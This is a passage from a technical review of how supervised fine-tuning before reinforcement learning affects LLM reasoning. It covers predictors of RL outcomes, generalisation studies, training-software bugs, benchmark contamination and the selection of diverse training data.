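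Scores after SFT can also understate a model's progress. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) ran RL from four checkpoints between 1,000 and 4,000 SFT steps. By step 2,000, scores after RL had jumped, although scores before RL had risen only moderately. A developer who judged by the scores before RL might have stopped SFT too early.

### What pass@1 leaves out

Suppose a model solves each of 60 questions half the time and never solves another 40, so its pass@1 is 30%. One SFT recipe makes it solve the same 60 questions 90% of the time, which raises pass@1 to 54%. Another recipe leaves those 60 unchanged but lets the model solve 20 of the other 40 questions 10% of the time, for a pass@1 of 32%. If RL then makes each model reliable on every question it sometimes solves, the model from the first recipe finishes at 60% and the model from the second at 80%.

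The first recipe produced gains that RL could have produced anyway. Repeated, short or uniform examples may raise the SFT score by making the model more reliable at what it could already do. Pass@64 is about 60% for the first model and 80% for the second, so it would have shown that the second recipe was better.

### Held-out loss and pass@64

Kang and colleagues tested two alternatives to pass@1. One was held-out loss, the SFT loss on reasoning examples that the model did not train on. As they repeated the training data, this loss eventually rose steeply while benchmark accuracy kept improving. Models with a higher loss gained less from RL.

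Their other predictor was pass@64. Taking exactly 64 attempts per question would give a noisy estimate, so they took 256. If $c$ of $n$ attempts succeed, the estimate for one question is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ randomly chosen attempts include no success. A question with 4 successes in 256 attempts has a pass@1 of 1.6% but a pass@64 of 69%.

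The table shows how well each measurement predicted the score after RL. A rank correlation of 1 means that the measurement ranked the models in exactly the same order as their final scores. R² is the share of the variation in final scores that a straight-line fit explained, calculated on models left out of the fit.

| What varied | Model | Measure | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
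| Training settings, one dataset | Llama | Rank correlation | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | | R² | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| | Mistral | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| | | R² | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Choice of dataset | Llama | Rank correlation | 0.69 | not tested | 0.94 |
| | | R² | 0.58 | not tested | 0.92 |
| | Mistral | Rank correlation | 0.70 | not tested | 0.98 |
| | | R² | 0.73 | not tested | 0.98 |

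Both alternatives beat pass@1 in every comparison, although pass@1 already ranked the models fairly well. However, the tests used few models, with 16 Llama and 10 Mistral models for training settings, and 17 and 12 for datasets. For Mistral's training settings, the R² values for pass@1 and pass@64 each have an uncertainty of more than 0.3, so the difference between them could be due to chance. The rank correlations for datasets are averages over three levels of SFT compute, which leaves about four Mistral models per level, and a random ordering of four models would be perfect one time in 24.

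Kang and colleagues also left Qwen out of these tests, because its final scores differed too little between SFT recipes. That removed many of the cases in which SFT was worse than no SFT, so the correlations provide little evidence about whether either predictor would identify such cases in advance. Mistral also had such cases, when SFT used small numbers of the shortest examples.

### Can held-out loss compare datasets?

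Kang and colleagues did not use held-out loss to choose between datasets. Each dataset had its own held-out examples, and a lower loss may only mean that those examples are easier to predict.

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, avoided this problem by testing every model on the same 199 held-out solutions. Their SFT sets ranged from about 1,000 to 889,000 examples and differed in difficulty. The lowest held-out loss a model reached during SFT predicted its ceiling after RL well. They estimated this ceiling by extending the training curve to unlimited compute. But the training and held-out solutions were all in the style of one model, DeepSeek-R1, and a common test set might be less fair to a model trained on solutions in another style.

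Ding and colleagues also advise starting RL when held-out loss has levelled off or begun to rise slightly. Although a rising loss is associated with smaller gains from RL, a model that starts with a higher score can gain less and still finish higher. More SFT lowers the final score only when it reduces the gain from RL by more than it raises the starting score.

### The same pass@64 with a different signal

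Pass@64 counts a question as nearly solved whether the model succeeds on 10% or 100% of its attempts. GRPO usually works with much smaller groups, for which this difference matters a great deal. Consider three checkpoints and groups of eight rollouts:

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every question 50% of the time | 50% | 100% | 99% |
| Solves half the questions 95% of the time and the rest 5% | 50% | 98% | 34% |
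| Solves every question 6% of the time | 6% | 98% | 39% |

The first two checkpoints look almost the same on both measurements, but the first produces about three times as many groups that GRPO can learn from. The second resembles the cue-following model described earlier. Pass@64 would reveal the problem only if the success rate on the weak half of the questions were much lower. At a success rate of 1%, for example, pass@64 on those questions drops to 47%.

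The attempts used to compute pass@64 already contain the missing information. For a question with $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the chance that a group of $g$ is mixed can be estimated as

$$1 - \left[\binom{c}{g} + \binom{n-c}{g}\right] \Big/ \binom{n}{g}$$

Averaging this over the RL questions would distinguish the first two checkpoints, but none of the studies discussed here tested it as a predictor.

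*Beyond Validation Loss* (Sun, Simchowitz and Song, 2026) trained robot-control models to imitate demonstrations and measured how often they succeeded from each starting position. Later checkpoints were more reliable from easy positions and less reliable from hard ones, so pass@1 rose or held steady while pass@k at large k fell. Of two checkpoints with similar pass@1, the one with higher pass@k was the better starting point for RL. But pass@k did not rank all checkpoints correctly. On some tasks, a much earlier checkpoint with low pass@1 and high pass@k outperformed later ones only after a large amount of RL.

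In Aphale and Liu's Qwen programming experiment, pass@64 barely separated the candidate checkpoints. The average scores of the five checkpoints ranged only from 0.897 to 0.932, a difference of about one and a half problems on a 40-problem test. The checkpoints after 1.9 and 5.8 epochs scored 0.901 and 0.897, although the first did far better during RL. Across all the runs, the rank correlations with peak pass@10 during RL were −0.75 for pass@1, −0.54 for pass@10 and +0.57 for pass@64, compared with +0.69 for the entropy used in their warning test.

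A lack of mixed groups at the start doesn't explain these results, since the checkpoints with more expected reward variance did worse in RL. The correlations also depend on which outcome we use. If we compare the five average checkpoints by their pass@10 at the end of RL instead of at the peak, the rank correlation is only 0.4 for pass@64 and 0.5 for entropy.

### Other failures

Pass@k can be a poor predictor of RL's outcome when the test questions differ from the RL questions. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applied in that order, they turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. Three fine-tuned models could do each operation alone but solved none of 150 held-out problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. After RL, two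 still scored zero, while the third, a Gemma model, reached a pass@1 of 47.6%. Before RL, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 RL training problems at least once, and those rare successes were apparently enough for RL to begin improving it.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random guessing gives a pass@64 of almost 100%. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, it gives about 6%. Qu therefore recommends checking the reasoning in a sample of the successful attempts.

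Pass@k also seems less dependable for comparing different kinds of SFT. In the experiment with 19 models, Zhang and colleagues found that neither pass@k at large k nor majority voting, which takes a model's most common answer, always ranked the models correctly.

Held-out loss can also fail to predict the outcome of RL. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on wireless-signal problems. The loss hardly changed late in SFT, but RL from the final checkpoint gave noticeably lower accuracy than RL from an earlier one.

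Pass@k and held-out loss can also give conflicting predictions. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compares Olmo3-7B models given the same number of SFT updates but different amounts of repetition. One epoch on 51,200 examples gave an average accuracy of 17.2%, and 32 epochs on 1,600 examples gave 38.8%. Pass@k, the share of questions solved at least once in 4 or 16 attempts, rose from 40.1% to 73.7%. Part of the improvement came from finishing more answers, since the one-epoch models finished only 24% of theirs. Held-out loss also rose with repetition, so a developer would choose the repeated data based on pass@k but avoid it based on loss. These scores come from before RL, so they don't show which choice would be better.

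Predicting a collapse may require other kinds of measurement. In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model to use a code tool and started RL after 1, 8 and 16 epochs. RL collapsed from the 1-epoch and 16-epoch checkpoints, even though the 16-epoch checkpoint had a higher pass@1 than the 8-epoch one. They recommend choosing a checkpoint by pass@k and response length. They also found that the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them gave the same tokens different probabilities. This mismatch, which pass@k doesn't measure, was about five times as large at 16 epochs as at 8.

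### What the predictions cost

Measuring held-out loss takes little compute because the model only has to process existing solutions. The entropy test takes even less, since the model processes only the prompts. Pass@64 takes more because the model has to generate many full answers. With 500 questions, 256 attempts each and a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, it could require about a billion tokens per checkpoint.

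A single RL run in Kang and colleagues' study took up to five days on eight GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours, so even a compute-heavy test can save compute overall by ruling out a few runs. They suggest discarding checkpoints that have both a low score and a high held-out loss, then ranking the rest by pass@64. Predicting the final score itself also requires running RL on a few of the models to fit the line. Some developers already choose checkpoints by pass@k. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025), the report on VibeThinker-1.5B, describes using SFT to reach a high pass@k and then RL to raise pass@1.

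Repeated attempts are even harder with robots, because someone must restore the same starting position each time. Sun and colleagues instead propose comparing the model's actions with held-out demonstrations, which requires no new robot trials.

### Would a test on variants predict better?

No known study has used a model's results on variants of its training questions to predict the outcome of RL. Such a test could help, because a model that relies on the phrase "right angle" and one that checks the angle can have the same pass@64 on questions in the usual wording.

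The wording of the RL questions would determine what the test could predict. If they all use the familiar wording, poor results on variants would be of little use for predicting the reward during training, though they might still predict how the model handles variants afterwards. If the RL questions mix wordings, the same results would also help to predict how many groups will be uniform.

The closest available data come from Jin and colleagues, who measured accuracy under a changed card-game rule before and after RL. Across the seven Qwen checkpoints tabulated earlier, the rank correlation between the two accuracies is −0.04, so accuracy before RL did not predict accuracy afterwards. Checkpoint 1,300 had the second-highest accuracy before RL and the lowest after it, while checkpoint 800 went from fifth place to first. However, some of the rank changes could be due to chance, and the unfamiliar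 arithmetic makes this an imperfect test of variants.

Average accuracy on variants may therefore be too crude. Comparing success rates for each wording would be more informative, but testing four wordings would take four times as many runs as testing one.

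## Is the fault in supervised fine-tuning itself or in how it is done?

The evidence suggests that the fault lies more in how developers use SFT than in the method itself. In several experiments, SFT generalised about as well as RL when the training set had more solutions per question, or when training on good solutions lasted longer. But most SFT sets are fixed, and many contain only one solution per question, so weaker generalisation is common even though the loss function doesn't make it inevitable.

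### Mathematics training that did not carry over

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) make the best case that the fault is in SFT itself. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with RL. For SFT, they used solutions written by the larger Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with the right answer. For RL, they used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem. They tested both models on mathematics, other reasoning tasks such as science and coding, and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following formatting instructions.

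| Average score | Before training | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

SFT seems to have helped with other reasoning, but almost all of the gain came from ACPBench, a planning test where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. On the other tests, the SFT model averages 37.5%, barely above the starting model's 36.6%, while the RL model averages 46.2%.

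Huan and colleagues also measured how far training had moved each model from its starting point, partly using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every token the same probability and grows as they differ. On the prompts of IFEval, the instruction-following test, the divergence from the starting model was 0.019 after RL and 0.283 after SFT on solutions that Qwen3-32B had written without extended reasoning. When one prompt asked for a resignation email, the SFT model's response was full of words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which belong in a long mathematical solution.

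Another measure is how far the models' internal activations shifted during training. Each layer's activations are averaged along the two directions in which they vary most, and the shift is how far those averages moved. RL caused a smaller shift than SFT on every group of tasks, but the size of the shift did not match the loss in performance. On tasks with little reasoning, the shift was 38.2 for the SFT model in the table and 36.9 for the RL model, although their scores were 32 points apart. The SFT model trained on solutions without extended reasoning had a much larger shift, 113.7, yet it scored 29.0%, higher than the other SFT model.

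Some of the low scores seem to come from problems with the answer format. HaluEval tests whether models can tell true content from invented content, and the SFT model scored 2.3%. Guessing would do far better, so the model probably gave answers that the scoring software couldn't read. That is a failure, but it doesn't show that the model had lost knowledge.

The same work compares public models. On tasks with little reasoning, all nine SFT models in the main comparison got worse and four of the five RL models improved. However, seven of the nine SFT models started from versions that could already follow instructions, while all five RL models started from base models, which had less of this ability to lose.

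### As many solutions as RL sees

Comparisons like this usually give SFT and RL the same questions but not the same number of solutions. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* tested whether that accounts for the gap. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per problem. RL raised the average score from 42.7 to 50.9 on five mathematics benchmarks, and from 33.8 to 43.8 on twelve tests of other abilities. They then fine-tuned fresh copies of the starting model on datasets of four sizes:

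- One correct solution per problem, about 15,000 in all.
- One correct solution for each problem that the RL run had solved at least once, about 10,000 in all.
- As many correct solutions to each problem as the RL run had found, about 39,000 in all.
- As many solutions to each problem as the RL run had sampled, about 138,000 in all. About 98,000 of these had wrong answers.

With one solution per problem, SFT roughly matched RL in mathematics but not on the other tests. Its scores on those tests improved when the training data left out problems that RL had never solved. Matching RL's number of correct solutions brought the SFT model close to RL, and adding the wrong solutions brought it level.

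Wrong solutions helped even though SFT makes them more likely and GRPO makes them less likely. The researchers suggest they helped because many of them contain correct steps. This fits Cai and colleagues' finding that incorrect puzzle solutions did little harm.

Solutions from the RL-trained copy of the model also worked better than solutions from the larger Qwen3-14B. At the full size of 138,000, the best mixture took 90% from the RL-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B. SFT on this mixture beat RL on the other tests. The best SFT result therefore depended on running RL first, as it did in Lin and colleagues' work. The experiment shows that the SFT loss can produce a model that generalises well, but it doesn't show that developers can skip RL.

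The original gap may also exaggerate the difference in reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten options per question, the starting model scored 9.2%, the RL model 45.7%, and the model trained on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem 1.1%. The starting model and the Qwen3-trained model did no better than guessing, so much of the RL model's lead on this test may have come from giving readable answers.

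### Why more solutions might help

The researchers think that larger datasets help because they include rarer methods. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each solution, which gave 138 methods in total. Models trained on larger datasets used rare methods more often on MMLU-Pro and solved more questions with them.

However, their measure of coverage partly reflects the size of the set. They count a method as covered if it appears at least 100 times. A method used in 0.1% of solutions would appear about 17 times in a set of 17,000 solutions and 138 times in a set of 138,000, so only the larger set would cover it.

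*Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* also proves a theorem about a model with a single attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, and each answer goes with a different method and a different clue in the question. In the SFT data, one method per question is common and the others are rare. A test question contains the clue for just one method, so only that method's answer is right. Let $p$ be the share of the SFT solutions to that question that use the method. For large $K$, the fine-tuned model's accuracy satisfies

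$$1 - \text{accuracy} = O(K^{-3}) \;\text{ if } p \ge \frac{1}{\log K}, \qquad \text{accuracy} \le \frac{1}{2} \;\text{ if } p \le \frac{1}{K}$$

RL reaches high accuracy for every method. Its reward is the same for all correct answers, so it strengthens the model's attention to every useful clue, while SFT strengthens attention to each clue in proportion to how often it is used in the data. Cheng and colleagues' theorem about demonstrated strategies has a similar logic.

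The guarantee for SFT is narrow. If we take the bounds literally for $K = 1{,}000$, a method needs a share of at least 14% to qualify. At most six methods can do so, which leaves at least 994 without a guarantee.

Adding solutions can still help, because $p$ refers to a single question. If a model uses some method in 10% of its attempts, one solution per question will demonstrate it on about 10% of the questions, while eight per question will demonstrate it at least once on about 57%.

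The result for RL is also idealised. The simplified model gives every correct method some probability from the start, though a real model may never sample some of them. The training step also uses the exact average reward instead of an estimate from a few rollouts.

### A dip followed by a recovery

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* suggests that earlier comparisons stopped SFT too soon. Huan and colleagues trained for only 1.5 epochs. In the newer experiment, researchers trained the same base model on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B. After one epoch, they saw the familiar pattern of a large improvement in mathematics, only small gains in some other reasoning scores, and worse instruction following.

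They then trained for eight epochs. Scores on several tests outside mathematics first fell, then recovered and passed the starting model's level. Early in training, responses became very long and kept exploring unproductive paths. Later they became shorter and more accurate. This suggests that scores fell because the model copied the length of the solutions before it learned to use the reasoning in them.

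The researchers also varied the training data. The first three datasets in the table use the same questions. The second contains only the final write-up from each long solution, and the third contains short solutions by people, some with missing steps. The last contains long solutions to Countdown, the equation puzzle described earlier. The scores are percentages, measured after eight epochs.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | Coding | Science | Instruction following |
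|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Long solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| Final write-ups only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Short human solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long Countdown solutions | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on the human solutions lowered every score in the table, and the scores recovered little or not at all with further training. An experiment with only this dataset would suggest that SFT doesn't generalise. But training on Countdown, which requires only basic arithmetic, improved scores in competition mathematics, coding and science. The researchers think the model learned general habits such as checking its work and backtracking when an approach fails.

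Here the HaluEval score rose from 54.7% to 72.8% after eight epochs on the long solutions, and it reached 75.2% in a separate run with one epoch and smaller batches. Short SFT therefore does not always cause the fall to 2.3% that Huan and colleagues observed in earlier work.

Model strength also mattered. After eight epochs on the same data, the 14-billion-parameter model improved broadly, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models improved less, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse. The smallest model also kept writing very long responses, while the larger ones did so only early in training.

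Repetition helped, as it did in Kopiczko and colleagues' experiment. Given 640 updates with the same batch size, eight passes over 2,500 problems produced a score of 61.7% on AIME 2024, while one pass over 20,000 problems produced 48.0%. But sixteen epochs at a high, constant learning rate led to broad declines, including in mathematics.

Long SFT made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, often after justifying compliance with phrases such as "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 67.3% of responses after training on long solutions, 31.0% after training on write-ups only, and 6.3% before training.

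The researchers also ran GRPO from the same base model, with the same questions and number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. But SFT used solutions from a stronger model, and the two methods used different amounts of compute, so this doesn't show that SFT is better in general.

### Can longer SFT both help and harm?

This recovery seems to conflict with the finding that RL often achieves less from over-trained checkpoints. The two results may be compatible because they concern different outcomes. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* measured accuracy right after SFT and did not continue with RL. Kang and colleagues found with Qwen that extra epochs can raise the score after SFT but lower the score after RL.

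The test tasks may matter too. In Jin and colleagues' card game, accuracy under the changed rule rose early and then fell, the opposite of a dip and recovery. Yu and colleagues suggest in their survey that the difference between the tasks could explain this. One difference is that every SFT example in the card game rewards counting a king as 10, while the test requires 13. Mathematical solutions don't conflict with coding questions in this way, and a habit of checking each step helps with both. Long SFT could therefore raise scores on ordinary benchmarks while making a model worse at tests that expose reliance on surface cues.

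Long solutions are also harder to memorise. The over-trained EvoLM-4B had memorised its solutions after 32 epochs, but a model trained for eight epochs on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens may still be far from memorising them. The number of epochs is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has memorised, especially when solution lengths differ.

Long solutions may not remove the risk, though. Kopiczko and colleagues also used them, and repetition still raised held-out loss. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, higher held-out loss was associated with smaller gains from RL. The intermediate checkpoints from the eight-epoch experiment are public, so others can run RL from them to test whether the risk remains.

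### SFT can widen the range of rollouts

SFT doesn't always make rollouts more alike. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three public models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of it fine-tuned on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, and that fine-tuned version after further training with RL. Each model had up to 640 attempts at 60 AIME questions. SFT raised pass@k considerably, and RL didn't raise it further.

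Deng and colleagues also counted how many of the most likely tokens it takes to make up 95% of the probability at each step. This count was higher in the fine-tuned model than in the base model, and also in two models they fine-tuned themselves. In the RL model it was no higher than in the base model. Yet both stages reduced the number of different final answers, RL more than SFT. Fine-tuning can raise the token count and still reduce the number of different answers if the model finds more ways to write a solution while more of its attempts reach the same answer.

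The set of questions that a model never solved also changed at each stage, and some questions that the base model could solve became unsolved after training. Chance may account for part of this. A model with a 0.1% chance of success on each attempt at a question has a 53% chance of failing all 640.

Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026), in *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, counted distinct solutions by sampling 256 attempts per question from public models and grouping attempts whose text overlapped heavily. The table gives the average number of groups per question for 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024 and for 7-billion-parameter models on HumanEval, a programming test.

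| Model | AIME, correct | AIME, incorrect | HumanEval, correct | HumanEval, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4.4 | 88.2 | 23.6 | 54.4 |
| RL only | 3.3 | 46.1 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| SFT only | 22.2 | 82.2 | 48.9 | 8.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 | 3.5 |

SFT increased the variety of correct solutions, and RL mainly removed incorrect ones. On AIME, the fine-tuned model produced many kinds of correct and incorrect solutions, which is a good starting point for GRPO. But the increase in the variety of correct solutions is partly a result of higher accuracy, because a model that gets only ten of its 256 attempts right can't have more than ten distinct correct solutions.

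Matsutani and colleagues found a similar contrast in individual steps. They sorted the sentences in all the attempts into 2,000 types and ranked the types by how often each model used them. Frequency fell roughly exponentially with rank. RL made it fall about 2.5 times as fast as in the base model, and SFT about a third as fast. If half of a base model's steps came from its 23 most common types, half would come from about nine types after RL and about 69 after SFT.

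These results differ sharply from those in *TMS*, where SFT on single reference solutions cut entropy by about two thirds. The DeepSeek models learned from a large and varied collection of long solutions, so the data probably explain much of the difference. But the public models in each comparison also differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the data.

### Two bugs in training software

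In some studies, SFT looked weak because the training software was faulty. Limozin, Durech and colleagues found two bugs in widely used programs (*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, 2026).

To save memory, training software often splits a batch into micro-batches, adds up their gradients and then updates the model once. The first bug was in DeepSpeed, a library that several training programs rely on. When a run kept the optimiser's data in the computer's main memory instead of on the GPU, only the first micro-batch's gradients reached the optimiser. With eight micro-batches, the model would learn from an eighth of the data, without any error message.

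The second bug gave every micro-batch the same weight, regardless of how many solution tokens it contained. If one micro-batch had 1,000 tokens and another had 10,000, each token in the first counted ten times as much as each token in the second.

The table shows what the bugs cost SFT with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, with standard deviations over three training runs.

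| Software | Average score after SFT |
|---|---|
| Both bugs | 48.3% ± 0.8 |
| Only the weighting bug fixed | 49.1% ± 0.9 |
| Only the gradient bug fixed | 53.4% ± 0.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0% ± 0.2 |
| A separate program with neither bug | 53.8% ± 0.1 |

Ordinary settings can matter as much as bugs. When Limozin and colleagues copied another paper's settings, including a learning rate ten times lower, the average fell from 53.8% to 48.3%.

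Several research groups had proposed methods that combine SFT and RL in a single stage, and had compared them with these weakened baselines. With correct software, SFT followed by RL averaged 57.0% on six mathematics benchmarks, while the best of five combined methods averaged 53.2%. With Llama-3.1-8B, SFT followed by RL scored 43.7% on five benchmarks and the best combined method scored 21.5%. With Qwen, however, the best combined method did better on three tests outside mathematics, scoring 62.5% against 59.9% for SFT followed by RL.

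The corrected runs are also evidence against the idea that SFT generally destabilises RL. Limozin and colleagues repeated both stages three times with different random seeds, and Qwen's final mathematics average had a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Entropy stayed roughly constant during RL. Llama's reward started at about 60% and kept rising. But the SFT set contained about 46,000 long solutions from DeepSeek-R1, so RL might be less stable after SFT on a small set of short solutions.

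The bugs could have affected other work discussed here. Huan and colleagues and the researchers who matched the number of rollouts both used LLaMA-Factory for SFT. LLaMA-Factory still had the weighting bug when Limozin and colleagues wrote, and the gradient bug could affect it under some memory settings. The weighting bug lowered scores by less than a point in the table above, too little to explain a 32-point gap. The gradient bug would have left the SFT models under-trained, which might have made SFT look worse than it is.

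### Noise in small benchmarks

Small differences between SFT and RL are often unreliable because the benchmarks are small. Each AIME set has 30 questions, so one question is worth 3.3 points. If a model has a 50% chance on each question, its score from a single attempt at the set has a standard error of about 9 points.

Averaging over many attempts reduces this noise, but training the model again can still change the score. Limozin and colleagues averaged 32 attempts per question on AIME 2024 in one version of their experiment, which used only 50 steps of RL, and still found a standard deviation of 2.7 points between training runs. Scores averaged over several benchmarks varied much less.

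By this standard, RL's leads of 3.7 points on AIME 2024 and 1.0 point on AIME 2025 in Huan and colleagues' work could easily be due to chance, but the gap on tasks with little reasoning is far too large for that.

### Remembered test questions

RL can also benefit from memorisation. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models the first 60% of each test question and let them continue. The table shows how often a model completed the question word for word.

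| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |

Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 questions. Its pretraining data evidently included many of the older questions, but not the newer ones.

RL can bring out such memories without teaching any mathematics. When Wu and colleagues rewarded rollouts at random, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 rose noticeably, but a Llama model's did not. They then trained on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which neither model could have memorised. Because exact answers were rare, they used a reward that also gave partial credit for close ones. Qwen improved steadily with this reward, but random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and performance collapsed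 when they reversed the reward.

One explanation for the effect of random rewards is GRPO's clipping rule. With a typical setting, the rule removes the incentive to move a token's probability further once it has changed by 20% from its previous value. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but once a probability has left this range, clipping leaves an average push back towards it. A token with a probability of 0.5 can leave the range at either end, at 0.4 or 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, so it can only leave at the lower end and its average push is upwards. Memorised answers consist mostly of such likely tokens, so GRPO strengthens them even when rewards are random.

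A model that has memorised its SFT solutions also gives most of their tokens very high probabilities, so RL might strengthen those solutions in the same way. However, Wu and colleagues studied only memorisation from pretraining.

Contamination may have inflated some of the gains from RL in the corrected runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. RL after SFT added 6.8 points on AIME 2024, which the model had partly memorised, but only 1.6 points on AIME 2025. This difference is weak evidence of inflation, because the two contests have different questions. The gains with Llama are easier to trust because the untrained model could not complete any AIME 2024 questions. RL raised Llama's score on that contest from 7.0% to 16.5%.

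## Which changes to fine-tuning reduce the problem, and do they help the later stage?

Several changes to SFT lead to better results after RL, but researchers have tested few of them on reworded or altered questions. The best evidence is for changing which solutions the model trains on. Some changes to the loss also help, although one popular change could in principle strengthen a surface cue.

### Choosing solutions that reason differently

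Developers often have more correct solutions than they need for SFT. In *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization*, Zhang, Wu and Li (2026) tested whether it matters which ones developers keep. They selected two sets of the same size from one pool, a "diverse" set with varied reasoning and a "similar" set with uniform reasoning. They then fine-tuned one copy of the same model on each set and kept the rest of SFT and RL identical.

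To compare solutions, they describe each one's route from question to answer with a list of numbers, called a "fingerprint". A program splits the text into steps and uses fixed rules to label each step with a type, such as setup, computation, verification or backtracking. The fingerprint records how often each type occurs, which types follow which, and where the solution branches or turns back. A solution that calculates straight through to the answer gets a very different fingerprint from one that tries an approach, abandons it and checks the next. Because the labels depend partly on the words in the text, the fingerprint also reflects some differences in wording.

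To build the diverse set, the selection program groups the fingerprints into clusters and gives each cluster a share of the places in proportion to its size. Within a cluster, it starts with the solution nearest the average. It then repeatedly adds the solution that is farthest from anything it has already chosen:

$$\text{next} = \arg\max_{i \notin S}\; \min_{j \in S}\; \lVert \phi_i - \phi_j \rVert$$

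Here $\phi_i$ is the fingerprint of solution $i$ and $S$ is the set chosen so far. Suppose five fingerprints in one cluster lie on a line at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the program must choose three solutions. The fingerprints average 4, so the program takes the solution at 4 first, then the one at 10, then the one at 1. The similar set consists of the three solutions nearest the average, at 4, 3 and 2.

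The main experiment used OLMo3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, and RLVE, a collection of programs, called environments, that generate puzzles and check the answers. Each SFT set had 50,000 solutions to puzzles from 64 environments. RL then used all 384 environments and harder puzzles. On the environments not used in SFT, the diverse model's pass@8 after RL was 16.9 percentage points higher.

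Each model had eight attempts at each of 5,682 test questions. The diverse model solved about 2,300 and the similar model about 1,220. Only 53 of the questions the similar model solved were missed by the diverse model, which solved 1,133 that the similar model missed. The diverse model also did better on puzzles harder than any in either training stage.

The advantage also held when one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, wrote all the solutions in the pool and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. After RL, the diverse selection led by 3.4 to 6.2 points in pass@8, averaged over ten mathematics competitions, across SFT sets of 10,000, 25,000 and 50,000 solutions.

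### How large is the practical gain?

The similar set is deliberately narrow, so these gaps are larger than what a developer would gain over ordinary practice. Random selection is a fairer baseline. Zhang, Wu and Li compared their method with random selection and several other methods on three public collections of solutions. Their method had the higher mean score after RL in every comparison, by a relative 1.2% to 10.8%. If the baseline scored 50%, that would be a gain of 0.6 to 5.4 percentage points.

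Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. The method needs little compute, though. Selecting from about 2.1 million solutions took three hours on one computer without a GPU, while the methods that ran a language model over every solution needed 64 to 232 GPU-hours.

The diverse set may also have differed from the similar set in more than its reasoning. In the RLVE experiment, the selection program did not balance the number of solutions from each environment, so the diverse set may have covered a wider range of puzzles. An experiment with only Sokoban puzzles suggests that this wider range isn't the whole explanation, because after RL the diverse model solved 53.6% of new boards within 64 attempts, compared with 31.4% for the similar model. However, the diverse set in that experiment could still have included more varied boards.

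Using several models to write the solutions is a cruder way to add variety. Zhang, Wu and Li fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on solutions to puzzles from 16 environments, then used RL on mathematics. With one author model, the student's pass@1 on MATH-500 was 34.1%. With twelve authors and the same number of solutions, it was 65.1%. But adding authors also changes which models write the solutions, and more authors did not always help. In a test with a smaller student and RL on other puzzles, the average mathematics score was 30.4% with two authors and 21.5% with five.

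### Did the varied solutions weaken surface cues?

Fine-tuning on varied solutions might help RL by producing more mixed groups, in which some attempts at a question succeed and others fail. Zhang, Wu and Li sampled eight attempts at each of 64 mathematics questions before RL. The model trained on diverse solutions had mixed groups on 54.7% of the questions, compared with 46.9% for the model trained on similar solutions and 51.6% for the model before SFT. The diverse model's average accuracy was slightly lower than the similar model's, so anyone choosing by accuracy alone would have started RL from the similar model.

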